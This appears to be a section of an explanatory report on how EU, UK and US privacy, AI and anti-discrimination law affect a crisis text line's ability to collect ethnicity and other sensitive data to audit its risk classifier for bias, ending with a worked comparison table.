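Explicit consent is the simplest Article 9 exception for an optional question. People must know what the answer is for, be free to refuse, and be able to withdraw consent later. These conditions are easier to meet after the conversation than during it. Many texters are children, and under recital 38, counselling services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent. Article 9 also has exceptions for research, statistics and substantial public interests, but these depend on further EU or national law.

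### The AI Act's exception for detecting bias

The EU's AI Act is one such law. Article 10(5) originally let providers (developers) of high-risk AI systems use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. A crisis line that used another company's classifier could not rely on this provision, and neither could the developer of a classifier outside the high-risk category.

The Digital Omnibus on AI widened the exception when it entered into force on 27 July 2026, a date reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which also covers deployers (organisations that use an AI system) and systems that aren't high-risk. According to National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities had recommended keeping the requirement that such uses be strictly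 necessary, and Mondaq reports that the final agreement reinstated it.

An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job effectively.
2. The organisation limits reuse by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
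4. No other party receives or sees the data.
5. The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it was strictly necessary to use the data.

A crisis line could argue convincingly that it meets the first condition, since neither inserted identities nor totals without group labels can reliably reveal a performance gap. The crisis line would still have to explain why anonymous answers from a volunteer panel wouldn't be enough.

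The fourth condition is harder to meet, because several privacy-preserving designs rely on an outside organisation to hold the labels. A contractor that acts only on the service's instructions may not count as another party, but Article 4a doesn't settle this. A service that wants an independent auditor would be safer asking texters for explicit consent to that arrangement.

The fifth condition makes it harder to audit small groups by combining several years of data. Crisis Text Line would need about 18 years of data to audit its smaller groups at the highest risk, and a European service would struggle to justify keeping ethnicity records for that long.

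Article 4a permits audits but does not require deployers, or anyone outside the high-risk category, to run them. Other parts of the Act will require providers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias. This duty starts on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law, which can include medical devices. The listed uses include emergency patient triage, but it is unclear whether this covers a crisis line's queue. Most systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

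The AI Act also excludes systems that exist only for scientific research, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. A university team with an experimental classifier would therefore probably need consent or the GDPR's research exception instead.

### The proposal to change the GDPR

A second Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR, was still a proposal in early December 2026. The European Commission wanted it to specify that information isn't personal data for one organisation just because another could identify the person. This could have made it easier to send coded chats to an outside auditor.

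On 21 October, EU member states agreed their negotiating position on the Digital Omnibus (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Their position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Negotiations on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament settles its own position.

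### HIPAA does not require the removal of race or gender

HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, covers health plans, clearinghouses that process health data, and providers that conduct certain standard transactions electronically, such as billing insurers. It also covers contractors that handle patient data for them. HIPAA no longer restricts the use of records once they have been de-identified by either of the two methods described in guidance from HHS, the US health department.

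In the first, Expert Determination, a qualified person concludes that the risk of identification is very small and documents the analysis. The second, Safe Harbor, requires the organisation to remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including:

- names, phone numbers and email addresses
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a zip code if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people
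- dates directly related to the patient, except the year
- exact ages over 89.

Safe Harbor's list of identifiers to remove does not include race, ethnicity or gender, so a hospital that deletes patients' race before sharing their notes has usually done more than the rule requires. The deletion may still be justified, because data do not qualify for Safe Harbor if the organisation actually knows that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS gives the example of a record that lists a patient's occupation as former president of the state university. A rare combination of race, age and diagnosis could create the same problem, but merging age bands might solve it without deleting race.

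Safe Harbor is fairly loose for text. An organisation must remove listed identifiers from clinical notes if they are recognisable, but HHS does not treat general awareness of re-identification studies as actual knowledge. The recent experiments with language models alone would therefore not prevent a hospital from sharing its notes under Safe Harbor. An expert would have more reason to consider those experiments.

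HIPAA lets a hospital use identifiable records for quality assessment without asking each patient, so it doesn't need to de-identify them for an internal audit. If it shares de-identified notes, it can label each one with a random code and keep the key so that its own staff could add later outcomes.

Crisis lines that bill nobody are usually outside HIPAA, as are apps that people download for themselves, unless they work for a covered organisation. A service outside HIPAA can't cite it as the reason its data lack group labels, though other rules may still apply, such as state privacy laws and the federal ban on deceptive business practices.

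### Research rules that favour untraceable data

The Common Rule, the US regulation on research with people, applies mainly to federally funded studies. If researchers receive existing data and can't readily identify the people in them, the project generally doesn't count as research with human subjects, so it needs no ethics approval under the rule. A new survey of adults can be exempt if the researchers record the answers in a form that doesn't readily identify anyone. Surveys with identifiable answers may need at least a limited review.

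None of these provisions requires researchers to remove race or gender, but deleting columns that might identify someone can be quicker than arranging a review. Doing so makes a study easier to approve and also rules out a fairness audit of the same data.

The exemption for surveys doesn't cover children, even if their answers are anonymous. A researcher who wants to ask teenage texters for their ethnicity may need a review that the same survey of adults would not. A service that checks its own classifier only to improve it is usually not doing research in this sense.

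### Section 1557 and tools that never receive race

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include any technology that supports clinical decisions. Since May 2025, covered organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with "input variables or factors that measure" race, sex or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool.

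This extra duty covers a formula that adjusts a patient's risk score for race. It probably doesn't cover a text classifier that receives only messages, even if the messages contain clues to the writer's race and the classifier misses Black patients more often. In a letter, HHS describes the duty in similar terms and says the rule doesn't prescribe particular steps. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) notes that the rule doesn't directly address implicit bias. An organisation that removes gender from a model's inputs could therefore be released from the duty to examine the model, even though the gap in performance between genders remains.

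The general ban still applies to such a classifier, but it doesn't require anyone to measure error rates or collect group labels. Enforcement is also uncertain. An unintended performance gap would normally count as disparate impact, and an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the regulation that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. HHS can't use those parts to act against a classifier that works worse for transgender patients. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, including those on decision support tools.

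The rule covers any provider that receives Medicare payments, according to DLA Piper, and crisis centres with HHS grants. It generally doesn't cover privately funded apps or charities. It applies to tools that assess health status but not to those that schedule patients, according to McDermott's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools*. A model that moves suicidal texters up a queue does some of both, though it mainly assesses risk.

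### Equality monitoring in the UK

UK data-protection law still largely follows the GDPR and, like it, treats ethnicity and health as special categories. But the Data Protection Act 2018 has a condition that suits fairness audits well. An organisation may use data on ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation without consent if it needs them to check whether different groups receive equal treatment. It must have a written policy, must not use the data to make decisions about the individual, and must not cause substantial damage or distress. It must also stop using a person's data within a reasonable time if that person objects in writing.

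The Equality Act 2010 gives a reason to use this condition. It prohibits indirect discrimination, which occurs when a practice that applies to everyone puts one group at a particular disadvantage and the organisation can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A classifier that misses more suicidal texters from one ethnic group could meet this description. The Act's ban on age discrimination in services protects only adults, so it wouldn't cover a classifier that works worse for 13-year-olds.

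Public bodies, and others when they carry out public functions, must also consider how their decisions affect equality. The Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in 2020, after Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. To protect privacy, the system deleted the faces of people who weren't on a watchlist almost immediately. The force therefore didn't know the race and gender of everyone it had scanned, so it couldn't check those data for bias. The court still found that the force had breached its duty, because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent testing, that the software was free of unacceptable bias. An NHS body that commissions an anonymous text service could face a similar argument.

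### A crisis line that wants to keep ethnicity answers

Suppose a crisis line asks texters an optional question about their ethnicity after each conversation. It wants to keep the answers for two years, linked to the conversations by a code, so that it can compare its classifier's true positive rate between ethnic groups.

| Setting | What permits it | What the line must do | Must it run the audit? |
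|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Explicit consent or Article 4a | Assess the privacy risks in advance, protect the answers and delete them on time | Not as a deployer under the AI Act |
| UK | The equality-monitoring condition or explicit consent | Write a policy, assess the privacy risks and respect written objections | No explicit duty, though public functions require attention to equality |
| US, part of a hospital covered by HIPAA | HIPAA's permission for quality assessment | Protect the answers like other patient data and limit staff access | No, though Section 1557 may require it to address risks if the classifier uses race as an input |
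| US, independent charity outside HIPAA | Generally no special federal permission needed | Keep its promises to texters and follow state law | Generally no |

The line may also hold answers from an earlier survey. If it asked European texters for consent only to describe its users in an annual report, that consent doesn't cover an audit, and the line can't contact anonymous texters to ask again. Article 4a and the UK's equality-monitoring condition don't depend on consent, but relying on them after promising texters a narrower use would be hard to defend as fair. A service that might want an audit later should therefore say so when it first asks the question.
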